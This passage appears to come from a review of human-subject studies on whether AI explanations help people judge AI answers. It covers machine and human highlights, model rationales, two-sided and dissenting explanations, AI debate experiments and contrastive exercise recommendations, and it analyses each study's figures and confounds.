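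For the machine highlights, Pafla and colleagues used two methods, integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Both trace an answer back through the model's calculations to estimate how much each word contributed. The researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, because people had highlighted about 15 on average. The human and machine highlights still overlapped by only about 20%. For the machine-written text, the researchers gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and the answer, and told it to explain in one or two sentences why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

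In the final stage, 136 new participants each judged whether eight answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. Each person saw one type of explanation, or none, and each group had 15 or 16 people. The highlights and the texts went with different sets of questions, so the two halves of the table can't be compared.

| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
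| **Questions with highlights** | |
| Human highlights | 72% |
| Machine highlights: integrated gradients | 81% |
| Machine highlights: relevance propagation | 73% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 72% |
| No explanation | 79% |
| **Questions with text** | |
| Human-written text | 77% |
| ChatGPT's text | 68% |
| A supporting sentence from the passage | 68% |
| No explanation | 73% |

People were 9 percentage points more accurate with human-written text than with ChatGPT's, but 9 points less accurate with human highlights than with those from integrated gradients. The differences were not statistically significant for either text (p = 0.33) or highlights (p = 0.28). Averaged over the two sets of questions, accuracy was 74% with human explanations, 72% with machine explanations and 76% with none.

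These groups were very small, so the 9-point advantage of human-written text has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The margin would likely be wider if it accounted for each person making eight decisions. The true difference could be close to zero or large enough to matter in practice. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could neither detect a small effect nor rule one out.

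The human-written texts were not typical either. For correct answers, the researchers chose from the six texts that clarified or contrasted something and left out the 60 that mostly repeated the passage. Most people's texts resembled the condition with a supporting sentence, in which participants were no more accurate than those who read ChatGPT's text. Any advantage of human-written text may depend on choosing the best writers.

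Another problem is that the explanations did not always support the same answers. The answers presented as the AI's came from people in the first stage in the human conditions, but from a language model called BERT in the machine conditions, so the wrong answers could differ. People who misread the passage explained a wrong answer they believed, while ChatGPT generated explanations for BERT's wrong answers. Some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others, whatever the explanation.

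Participants' decisions depended far more on whether the AI was right than on the type of explanation. Across all nine groups, participants accepted 95% of the correct answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones, even though they had the passage in front of them.

### Why people prefer explanations that do not improve their decisions

Participants in both experiments liked the human explanations better. On the beer reviews, 53% of people who saw the researcher's highlights in the adaptive condition found the explanations useful, compared with 38% of those who saw LIME's. On the book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. Bansal and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test it for significance. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, participants rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than highlights from integrated gradients (p < 0.001), and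 also preferred the human highlights to those from relevance propagation.

But participants found it just as helpful when the researchers highlighted only the answer. They may have wanted only to know where to look, which does not require a person's judgement about what counts as a reason. People who saw highlights from integrated gradients also took longer than those who saw human highlights or just the answer. In the review tasks, around 30% of the participants who mentioned using the explanations said the highlights helped them read faster. Human highlights may therefore save time even if they do not improve accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues left the effect on speed to future research.

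With text explanations, however, participants trusted the AI more when they saw a sentence from the passage than when they read ChatGPT's explanation, but they did not rate human-written text reliably higher than ChatGPT's. Pafla and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's longer explanations may have made participants suspicious, or that people prefer short ones. A quotation is also easy to check against the passage.

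Participants who trusted the AI more were less accurate (r = −0.38, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Accuracy was also lower among those who were more satisfied with the explanations (r = −0.25) or found them more helpful (r = −0.26). This is partly because half of the AI's answers were wrong by design, which made trusting it a poor strategy. The relationship might disappear or reverse with an AI that is right 95% of the time. The direction of cause is also unclear, because participants rated their trust at the end, and those who had noticed more mistakes had good reason to give a lower rating.

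Highlights from integrated gradients received the lowest helpfulness ratings, but the people who saw them were the most accurate. Pafla and colleagues suspect that unhelpful highlights made people examine the answers more carefully. However, the group with no explanation scored almost as well, so people may have ignored highlights that made little sense to them. If so, the highlights didn't improve decisions and only avoided the harm that a convincing explanation can do.

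In theory, human-written explanations might also make errors harder to catch. Machine highlights depend on the model's calculations, so they may look odd when the model is wrong, which can alert the reader. A person who writes an explanation for the AI's answer usually knows nothing about those calculations. If they write it well, the reasons given for wrong answers will look as good as those for right ones.

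The quality ratings do not clearly support this theory. Participants rated human highlights higher than those from integrated gradients when the answer was correct, but there was no reliable difference when it was wrong. The gap in perceived quality between right and wrong answers was therefore larger for human highlights, which should have made them better at alerting people to wrong answers. Yet the people who saw them were not more accurate. One reason may be that participants rated each explanation after deciding whether the answer was correct. Someone who had already rejected an answer would naturally rate its explanation low, so the rating may reflect the decision rather than what led to it.

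Pafla and colleagues noticed a similar problem in themselves while preparing the study. They thought highly of machine highlights that marked the words they would have marked, and were disappointed by the others. They call this explanation confirmation bias. It would make human highlights popular whether or not they help anyone spot a mistake, because people tend to agree on which words matter.

### Does the content matter more than the author?

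Some human explanations may be more useful than others. In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied how people assess building damage from satellite images taken before and after a natural disaster. Relief agencies need these assessments quickly. Volunteers can make them after a little training, by looking for signs such as a collapsed roof, nearby debris or surrounding water.

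Morrison and colleagues first asked people to assess pairs of images and explain their assessments convincingly. They identified four strategies in these explanations, then showed examples to new participants as if an AI had produced them. Causal explanations improved people's accuracy and helped them rely on the AI more appropriately when it was wrong. This result is more encouraging than those for highlights or for arguments about exam questions, although the researchers describe it as an initial insight.

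Causal explanations could also lead people to rationalise the AI's error when it gave the right level of damage but marked the wrong location. In a hypothetical case, the AI correctly reports severe damage but marks an intact house next to the ruined one. A reader told that floodwater caused the damage might start to see signs of flooding around the intact house. Because the explanation is sensible and the damage level is correct, the reader has little reason to doubt the location.

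Morrison and colleagues compared human strategies with each other, not with the output of explanation software. Their result suggests that giving a cause can help, but not that a person has to give it. If causal content is what matters, a model that described causes equally well should have the same effect.

Model-written text can be unhelpful. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, asked people to answer a question, read a language model's rationale (a short text meant to support an answer), and answer again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They called a rationale useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and not useful if the answer was wrong after reading it. If the answer was right both times, they classified the rationale as "unsure", because people may not have needed it.

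The questions came from two datasets, StrategyQA and OBQA. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. OBQA has multiple-choice questions. The table combines the results for GPT-3 and two versions of T5, a smaller model.

| | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful (wrong before, right after) | 18% | 15% |
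| Not useful (wrong after) | 35% | 55% |
| Unsure (right both times) | 47% | 30% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that few rationales helped people and many misled them. The table does not show how many were misleading, because the "not useful" row combines people who were right before reading the rationale with people who were wrong all along, and only the first group was misled. On StrategyQA, the majority answer was right 65% of the time after people read the rationales, but it could have been right anywhere from 47% to 82% of the time before. So the rationales could have raised or lowered accuracy overall.

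A rationale can also be useful even when it contains a false statement. In the Al Capone case, the model wrote that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The Harlem Renaissance date is wrong by more than two centuries, but the rationale still led people to the correct answer, "yes". A careful human writer would probably not make this mistake, but correcting it would not have improved the decision.

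The study also included reference rationales, which the researchers call gold rationales. They tested these only on follow-up questions, which rephrased the original question, reversed its answer or required similar reasoning. People's accuracy on the follow-up questions improved most after they read the gold rationales. Although people usually write such rationales, this result does not show that human authorship helped. The gold rationales supported the correct answer, whereas the models' rationales supported the models' own answers, which were right only 57–67% of the time on StrategyQA. A fair comparison would need human-written rationales for the same wrong answers.

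Another result suggests that imitating the reference rationales is not the best way to improve a model's explanations. The similarity between a model's rationale and the reference had almost no relationship with how useful people found the rationale in practice (0.04 on StrategyQA, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Joshi and colleagues also trained T5-large, the smaller of the two T5 versions, by rewarding it for rationales that helped another language model answer the follow-up questions. The share of useful rationales rose from 15% to 17%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44% to 40%. These gains are small, and all of these models are now several generations old. Current models would probably make fewer factual errors, but they could also defend a wrong answer more fluently.

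### When readers know who wrote the explanation

Bansal, Pafla, Morrison and their colleagues all presented human explanations as the AI's. In the review tasks, for example, participants saw the researcher's highlights as the work of an AI named Marvin. This keeps attitudes towards people and machines from influencing the result. The experiments therefore test whether an AI would be more helpful if it explained itself as a person does, not whether people decide better when they know that a colleague or an expert wrote the explanation.

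Pafla and colleagues hid the source of the explanations because Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) had found that people considered identical assessments fairer and more trustworthy when they believed that a person, rather than an algorithm, had made them. That result is about assessments, and a label on an explanation could have a weaker effect, especially if readers still know that the recommendation came from an AI.

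*The Explanation That Hits Home* (2024) reports a study in which 20 participants considered cases of subtle sexism, with explanations from people and from an AI as text or audio. Tone, grammar, the sophistication of the argument and its relation to the reader affected how participants perceived an explanation, and these effects depended on who they thought the author was. The study did not measure the accuracy of decisions, which would be hard to define for such a subjective question.

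Participants also used these characteristics to guess who had written an explanation. This could be a problem for experiments that hide or change the source. If a text labeled "AI" contains a personal anecdote, readers may not believe the label. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants afterwards who they thought wrote each explanation.

If a human label made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, it would improve accuracy in the review tasks, where the AI was right 84% of the time, but not in the reading task, where the AI was right half the time.

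An experiment that varied both the author and the label would need enough wrong answers to measure overreliance, and far more than 15 people in each group.

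## Do arguments for both answers reduce reliance on wrong advice?

Showing people arguments for both answers can make them less likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI, but also less likely to accept a right one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment with the clearest result also removed the AI's verdict when it added a second argument.

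A one-sided explanation gives the reader nothing to compare it with. If it contains a misread date or number, an argument for the other answer may draw attention to the mistake. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) treat explanations as arguments and compare the reader to a judge, who should hear both parties. Miller goes further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the software supplies the evidence for and against it, without having to recommend anything.

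However, a language model can argue for any answer. When the recommendation is right, the second argument supports a wrong answer, and a reader who cannot check the facts may believe it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes limiting this harm by giving reasons against the AI's prediction only when the user's trust in it is high.

### Five ways to help people check a claim

Si and colleagues selected 200 claims that crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia pages to fool other people. Half the claims were true, and each took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. The 80 participants, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each. That makes 1,600 judgements, although the paper reports 1,500.

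One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third read a one-sided explanation from GPT-3.5-turbo, a fourth read the model's arguments for "true" and "false" side by side, and a fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation. The model received the same ten paragraphs before writing its explanations, which raised the accuracy of its one-sided verdicts from 59.5% to 78%.

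| What people saw | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns divide the claims by whether the model's one-sided verdict was right or wrong, even for the groups that never saw that verdict. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided explanation raised accuracy by 21 percentage points where the verdict was wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it by 14 points where the verdict was right (p = 0.008). People shown the passages were about as accurate as those shown the two-sided explanation where the verdict was wrong and somewhat more accurate where it was right, though neither difference was significant.

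People who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those with only the passages and more than twice as long as those with only the explanation. People who had only the one-sided explanation spent about as long on claims where it was wrong as on claims where it was right. In Kim and colleagues' paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people took longer when the model's answer came with sources, especially if the answer was wrong.

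Adding the explanation to the passages helped little. When the model was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. Most people who saw both said they based their judgement on the passages, but the model's verdict may still have influenced them.

When participants who saw two arguments described how they had reached their decisions, 42% of the descriptions were about which side seemed stronger. Comparing the sides worked when the wrong one was visibly weak, but GPT-3.5 could also invent a fact to support the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. GPT-3.5 correctly ranked him fifth in its argument for "false", but just repeated that he was third in its argument for "true", and some participants believed it.

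In another 27% of the descriptions, people said that both arguments had pointed to the same answer. For a claim about "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*, even the supporting argument included the point that there was more than one sled. Similarly, in 41% of the cases where people caught mistakes in one-sided explanations, they noticed that the explanation contradicted its own verdict. A stronger model would probably make fewer such slips, so readers in either condition would have fewer clues that its advice was wrong.

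### How accurate must the AI be before one side is better?

The accuracy figures make it possible to calculate when the second argument stops being useful. If a is the share of claims on which the AI is right, one-sided and two-sided explanations lead to equal accuracy when:

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) = 0.73a + 0.56(1 − a)

This simplifies to 0.14a = 0.21(1 − a), so a = 0.60. Two-sided explanations therefore lead to more correct decisions than one-sided explanations only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. The same calculation for passages gives 0.08a = 0.19(1 − a), so one-sided explanations lead to more correct decisions than passages if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time.

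| AI's accuracy | One-sided | Two-sided | Passages | Passages and one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| 60% | 66% | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| 80% | 77% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| 95% | 84% | 72% | 78% | 85% |

The table assumes that improving the AI doesn't change people's accuracy on the claims it gets right or on the claims it gets wrong. This is probably not exactly true. People who learn that an AI is usually right will probably accept more of its verdicts, both right and wrong. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to detect. A better model may write a more convincing argument for the wrong side, which would make two-sided explanations less useful than they were with GPT-3.5.

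The break-even points are also imprecise because each group had 16 people and the model was wrong on only about four of each person's 20 claims. Given how much individual scores varied, the 60% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose that accepting a wrong verdict does ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, as it might for a newspaper that would rather hold back a true story than print a false one. The condition then becomes 0.14a = 10 × 0.21(1 − a), and two-sided explanations remain better until the AI is right about 94% of the time. If the newspaper has time to read the passages, those would be better than two-sided explanations once the AI is right more than about 77% of the time.

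### Was it the second argument or the missing verdict?

The improvement from 35% to 56% may come partly from hiding the model's verdict, which only readers of the one-sided explanation saw. With no verdict to copy, readers given both arguments would probably have agreed with the model less often even if they had ignored the arguments.

Some participants could still work out the recommendation, because the two arguments sometimes reached the same conclusion. Bansal and colleagues ran a cleaner test, showing both arguments with the recommendation visible, and found no reliable difference in overall accuracy between one-sided and two-sided explanations.

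Other studies also changed several things at once. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people different kinds of help with fact-checking AI output. Showing the AI's label, confidence and explanation led to overreliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This fits Si and colleagues' results for passages, but it does not show whether the label or the explanation caused the overreliance.

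Miller's proposal deliberately omits a recommendation, and tests of it in two papers had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice with this approach than with a recommendation and an explanation, although they also rejected slightly more correct advice. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), evidence for and against did not improve decisions compared with other kinds of AI support or with no AI. Participants in that experiment had to click to see the evidence, so the result may be partly because some looked at very little of it.

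Naming an alternative without arguing for it may not be enough to reduce reliance on wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two candidate answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This helped on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not help meaningfully on the 76 it got wrong. One possible reason is that both candidates can be wrong.

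### Dissent from a second model

Reingold and colleagues kept the recommendation visible in every condition. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or came from writers who knew only the hotel's name and website. A simple text classifier gave a verdict on each review and was wrong on eight. There were four groups of about 45 people:

- The first saw only the verdict.
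- The second also saw highlighted words that supported it.
- The third saw the same highlights, then a line saying that another model predicted the opposite, with that model's supporting words.
- The fourth saw the verdict with words for and against it, all from the original model.

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw only highlighted words supporting the recommendation (p < 0.001). The recommendation was always shown, so hiding it cannot explain the difference. But the second model gave both a verdict and an argument. People who saw words for and against from a single model had a second argument but no rival verdict, and they accepted more wrong verdicts than the dissent group (p = 0.009). Learning that another model disagreed may therefore have had more effect than the highlighted words. Testing this would have required a group that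 saw the disagreement without highlights.

It is still unclear whether dissent helped people to recognise the wrong verdicts. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and Reingold and colleagues took this as a sign that people had not just become more sceptical of everything, which would have lowered accuracy. But the drop could have been small, because the first model was right on 12 reviews and wrong on eight. If people became 10 percentage points less likely to accept each verdict, they would make 1.2 fewer correct decisions on the 12 reviews and 0.8 more on the eight, which lowers accuracy by only 2 points. A comparison between groups of 45 people would usually not detect so small a drop.

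Participants saw a dissenting model on all 20 reviews because the researchers had picked reviews on which the two models disagreed. In the full test set, the models disagreed on only 10% of reviews. A real system could show dissent only in those cases and avoid raising doubts about the rest. But it would miss many errors, because similar models often make the same mistakes. When Reingold and colleagues trained further models to dissent, these corrected only 28–40% of the original model's errors. On the others, readers would get no warning because both models would give the same wrong answer.

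### Arguments written by people

A study can also separate the arguments from the verdict by leaving out the recommendation. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, each with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

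The 194 readers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They always had access to the story, but not enough time to read it. Some saw nothing else, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. Accuracy also depended on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, so the figures are ranges:

| What readers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
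| Story only | 63–70% |
| Story and quotations | 72–74% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% |

The quotations helped, even though half of them came from someone defending a wrong answer. The arguments gave no further benefit and may have done slight harm. Readers tended to choose the answer supported by more text. Each extra ten words of argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, and each extra quotation made them about 4.2 points more likely. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the readers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. Some participants in the hotel study similarly followed whichever model had highlighted more words.

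Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither replied to the other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added rebuttals. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. A second side is supposed to expose flaws in the first, and here the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

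The 16 readers in this experiment had performed best in a pilot. They had up to five minutes per judgement and could decline to answer. They chose the right answer 75% of the time without arguments, 73% with arguments, and 72% after reading the rebuttals. When the researchers increased the penalty for mistakes, readers declined more often, and about 13–14% of their answers were wrong with or without arguments. None of the differences between arguments and no arguments was statistically significant.

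These results are less favourable to two-sided explanations than those of Si and colleagues, whose readers did better with two arguments than with the claim alone. But GPT-3.5's arguments contained facts from Wikipedia that those readers could not otherwise see, whereas all readers in the second reading experiment had quotations from the story. In both cases, arguments for two answers were no better than the underlying evidence.

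### Debates between AI systems

AI debate extends the two-sided explanation by having two copies of a model defend opposite answers and respond to each other over several rounds. A person then decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

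Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debates and sessions with a single adviser on disputed claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources over three rounds, and participants could ask it questions. Participants judged each claim before and after the exchange, in 448 sessions of each format.

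Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and went from 61% to 60% after an adviser session. The difference came mainly from participants with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56% with the adviser. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of their adviser sessions, compared with 9% of their debates. Sceptical participants improved in both formats, and debate had no reliable advantage for them (p = 0.2).

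The adviser was wrong in about half of the sessions by design, which makes it a much less reliable source than most people would choose to consult. The published figures allow a break-even calculation here too. After talking to the adviser, participants were right 84% of the time when it had defended the right answer and 37% when it had defended the wrong one. These figures are close to the 87% and 35% for one-sided explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues. The single adviser would match the 70% accuracy of debate when:

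0.84a + 0.37(1 − a) = 0.70

This gives a ≈ 0.70. If people responded the same way to an adviser that is right more than 70% of the time, they would make more correct decisions with it than with a debate. They might trust such an adviser more, though, which would increase both the benefit of its right answers and the damage from its wrong ones.

Debate had a clearer advantage in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. The adviser made many participants confident in wrong answers, which matters if they have to decide when to seek a second opinion.

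*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only funded exploratory research. Each person judged one debate, and the researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

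As in the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser defended the wrong answer half of the time. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51% to 49% with a single adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 90 people, its final score is also not clearly better than guessing.

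Earlier studies suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debate led to better decisions than a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes with a single human adviser in that study to the adviser obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. When the judge can see everything the debaters can, debate has not consistently beaten answering the question directly, although that result comes from AI judges.

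Judges may need an opposing adviser more when advisers are more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. The researchers had held the advisers' error rate constant, so the judges became less accurate. Outside the laboratory, a stronger model would also be wrong less often, and these experiments cannot show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers would have to compare debate with the way people normally use a chatbot, where the model gives the answer it considers correct and explains why.

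## Do explanations that compare the AI's choice with the user's likely choice improve judgement?

In a large experiment on choosing exercises, people who had read comparisons made better decisions later, without the AI, than people who had read one-sided explanations. While the AI was helping, the comparisons did not make people more accurate, and people followed its wrong recommendations just as often.

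### Why a comparison might teach more

People who rely on an AI for years may lose the ability to do the job without it. Buçinca and colleagues, who ran the exercise study, cite accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only when they lost access to software they had used for years. They also cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decision-making, even though the explanations contained facts worth learning.

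People may accept an AI's recommendation and only skim the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a careful reader may learn little, because the explanation does not address what the reader got wrong. In their example, a clinician has medication B in mind when the AI recommends medication A. A list of A's merits leaves the clinician wondering what is wrong with B. A comparison could show that B has a shorter course of treatment but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs. It leaves out what the two drugs have in common, so there is less to read.

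This works only if the software correctly identifies B as the option the clinician had in mind. Existing methods usually take the AI's own runner-up as the foil (the alternative in the comparison), but the user may have been considering a different option. Users could enter their own choice first, but people tend to dislike getting advice after they have made a decision. Buçinca and colleagues therefore tried to predict the user's choice.

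### How the software builds a comparison

The software starts by choosing the fact, which is the exercise it will recommend. It scores each exercise for a fictional character with a formula:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Each g measures how well the exercise suits the character in one respect, such as flexibility, and each w is a weight for how important that respect is. The researchers asked a kinesiologist, a specialist in human movement, to rank exercises for 12 characters. They then fitted the weights to the 322 pairs from these rankings in which one exercise was better than the other. For characters left out of the fitting, the formula identified the better exercise in 86% of pairs.

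The software predicts the foil using the same formula, but with weights fitted to the unaided choices of 20 crowdworkers, who made five choices each. The foil is the exercise, other than the fact, that this lay model scores highest. The lay model was less accurate, predicting 69% of pairs correctly, partly because the crowdworkers often disagreed with one another.

For each exercise, the software then multiplies every g by the expert's weight. It then subtracts the foil's results from the fact's. The table shows this with invented numbers for Natalie, whose goals are muscle and flexibility.

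| Feature | Pilates | Resistance training | Expert's weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 × (3 − 1) = +6 |
| Suits her fitness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes place indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to +2, so Pilates is the better choice. Suppose lay people give muscle a weight of 3 and flexibility a weight of 1, but otherwise agree with the expert. Resistance training then scores 15 and Pilates 11, so resistance training is the foil.

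Finally, GPT-4 turned the differences into prose. Its prompt contained the character's description, the two exercises and the features on which each was better. It had to concede the foil's advantages in the first sentence, then give reasons only where the fact was better. In Natalie's case, fitness and setting were left out because the two exercises tied on them. GPT-4 also added background knowledge where needed, such as that cardio helps with weight loss. One of the researchers read all the explanations and found that GPT-4 sometimes confused indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors.

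The lay weights affect only the choice of foil, and the reasons in the explanation come from the expert's weights. The software therefore predicts what people will choose, but not why. Someone who believes that resistance training is best for flexibility would get the same explanation as someone who overlooked Natalie's wish to become more flexible.

The foil was often not the most popular choice. For 60% of a set of 50 new characters, the lay model and the expert model picked the same exercise, so the researchers used the lay model's second choice as the foil, although the screen still said that "many people" would choose it. The foil also matched the expert model's own second choice about 63% of the time, so the new method often produced the same foil as the usual method, which uses that second choice.

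### What people learned

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628. Participants took an unaided test, made 14 decisions in one of five conditions, then took another unaided test. One group had no AI help, and another saw one-sided explanations of the AI's choice. The other three groups saw the AI's choice compared with a different alternative: the choice the person was predicted to make, a randomly chosen option, or the choice the person had already made. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 10 of the 14 tasks (71.4%). People without help were right about 30% of the time.

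| Condition | Unaided accuracy afterwards | Overreliance during the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

People who saw explanations comparing the AI's choice with the user's predicted choice scored 8 percentage points higher than those who saw one-sided explanations, after adjusting for scores on the first test (p = 0.02). That is 0.4 more correct answers out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate while the AI was helping (56% and 58%), so people learned more without making noticeably worse decisions.

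The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help. Some people in the no-AI group probably scored that low too, and removing them would have raised the group's average. This problem does not affect the difference between contrastive and one-sided explanations, because the same rule applied to both.

It is less clear that the comparison itself caused the learning. When GPT-4 wrote a comparison, it received a list of the features that made the difference. When it wrote a one-sided explanation, it received only the recommended exercise and the kinesiologist's general criteria, and had to choose which criteria to mention. The comparisons therefore contained more information about the expert's priorities. A one-sided explanation such as "Pilates, mainly for flexibility" might have taught people just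 as much, but the experiment did not include one.

The final test immediately followed the assisted tasks and used the same seven exercises, so it cannot show whether the learning lasts or carries over to other decisions. The correct answers and the explanations came from the same expert formula, so participants were learning to agree with one kinesiologist. Their agreement probably reflects some real expertise, because another person who identified as a kinesiologist scored 96% in an earlier version of the study.

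The benefit was larger for people who scored high on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh new evidence against one's beliefs. After comparisons with a predicted foil, more open-minded people scored 52% and less open-minded people scored 42% (p = 0.01). After one-sided explanations, they scored 40% and 38%, respectively. Comparisons may therefore widen the gap between people who already consider alternatives and people who do not. People who reported on a separate questionnaire that they enjoy hard thinking did not benefit more than others.

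Participants could not tell how much they had learned. Their ratings of their own competence had no correlation with their actual improvement.

### Does the foil have to be the reader's own choice?

People who saw the AI's choice compared with their own actual choice scored 43% afterwards. This was not reliably different from the scores of people who saw a comparison with a predicted choice (47%) or a one-sided explanation (39%). If comparisons work by addressing what a particular reader got wrong, the comparison with the reader's actual choice should have worked best.

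This result doesn't fit the theory well, but the condition differed in other ways. Whenever someone had already picked the AI's exercise, there was nothing to compare, so they saw a one-sided explanation. People in this condition also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a comparison before deciding, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that they were wrong. They did learn something, since their first choices improved over the 14 tasks.

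Scores were higher with the predicted foil (47%) than with the random one (41%), but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise, such as swimming, usually meets some of a character's needs. A random drug would often be useless or dangerous for the patient, and comparing it with the AI's choice would waste the clinician's time. The choice of foil may therefore matter more in medicine than it did in this experiment.

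They also suggest that a separate model for each user could choose better foils. A perfect model would predict exactly the choices that people in the own-choice group entered, but it could show the comparison before users committed to a choice.

### Why overreliance did not fall

When the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among seven options. People without AI help were right on 29% of the same tasks. Contrastive explanations did not reduce this harm, even though they showed people a second option.

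The main reason may be that the second option was also wrong. To make the AI's mistakes believable, the researchers had it recommend the wrong answer that the lay model ranked highest. The foil was the wrong answer ranked next, and the explanation compared the two in favour of the first. A reader who relied on the comparison would choose between two wrong exercises, when the right one was among the other five.

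People who rejected the AI's recommendation were also more likely to choose an exercise if they had seen it as the foil than if they had read a one-sided explanation. The effect was about as large for random foils as for predicted ones. The foil was wrong whenever the AI was right, so some people who rejected good advice probably made the mistake that the comparison was meant to prevent.

The result might be different if the AI made mistakes that people do not usually make, because the lay model's top answer would then often be right. A comparative explanation would show the reader that answer but give reasons against it, whereas a two-sided explanation would include reasons for it.

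Asking people to decide first did not help either, although it had reduced overreliance in earlier research with one-sided explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a comparison is more persuasive after people have decided because it gives specific reasons why their own choice is worse. If so, the same reasons that help people learn also make comparisons risky when the AI is wrong. In this study, the AI supported even its wrong recommendations with true facts about exercise, but an AI that gave false reasons could teach people false information. The researchers recommend showing comparisons only when the AI is confident.

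### Comparisons that describe agents and robots

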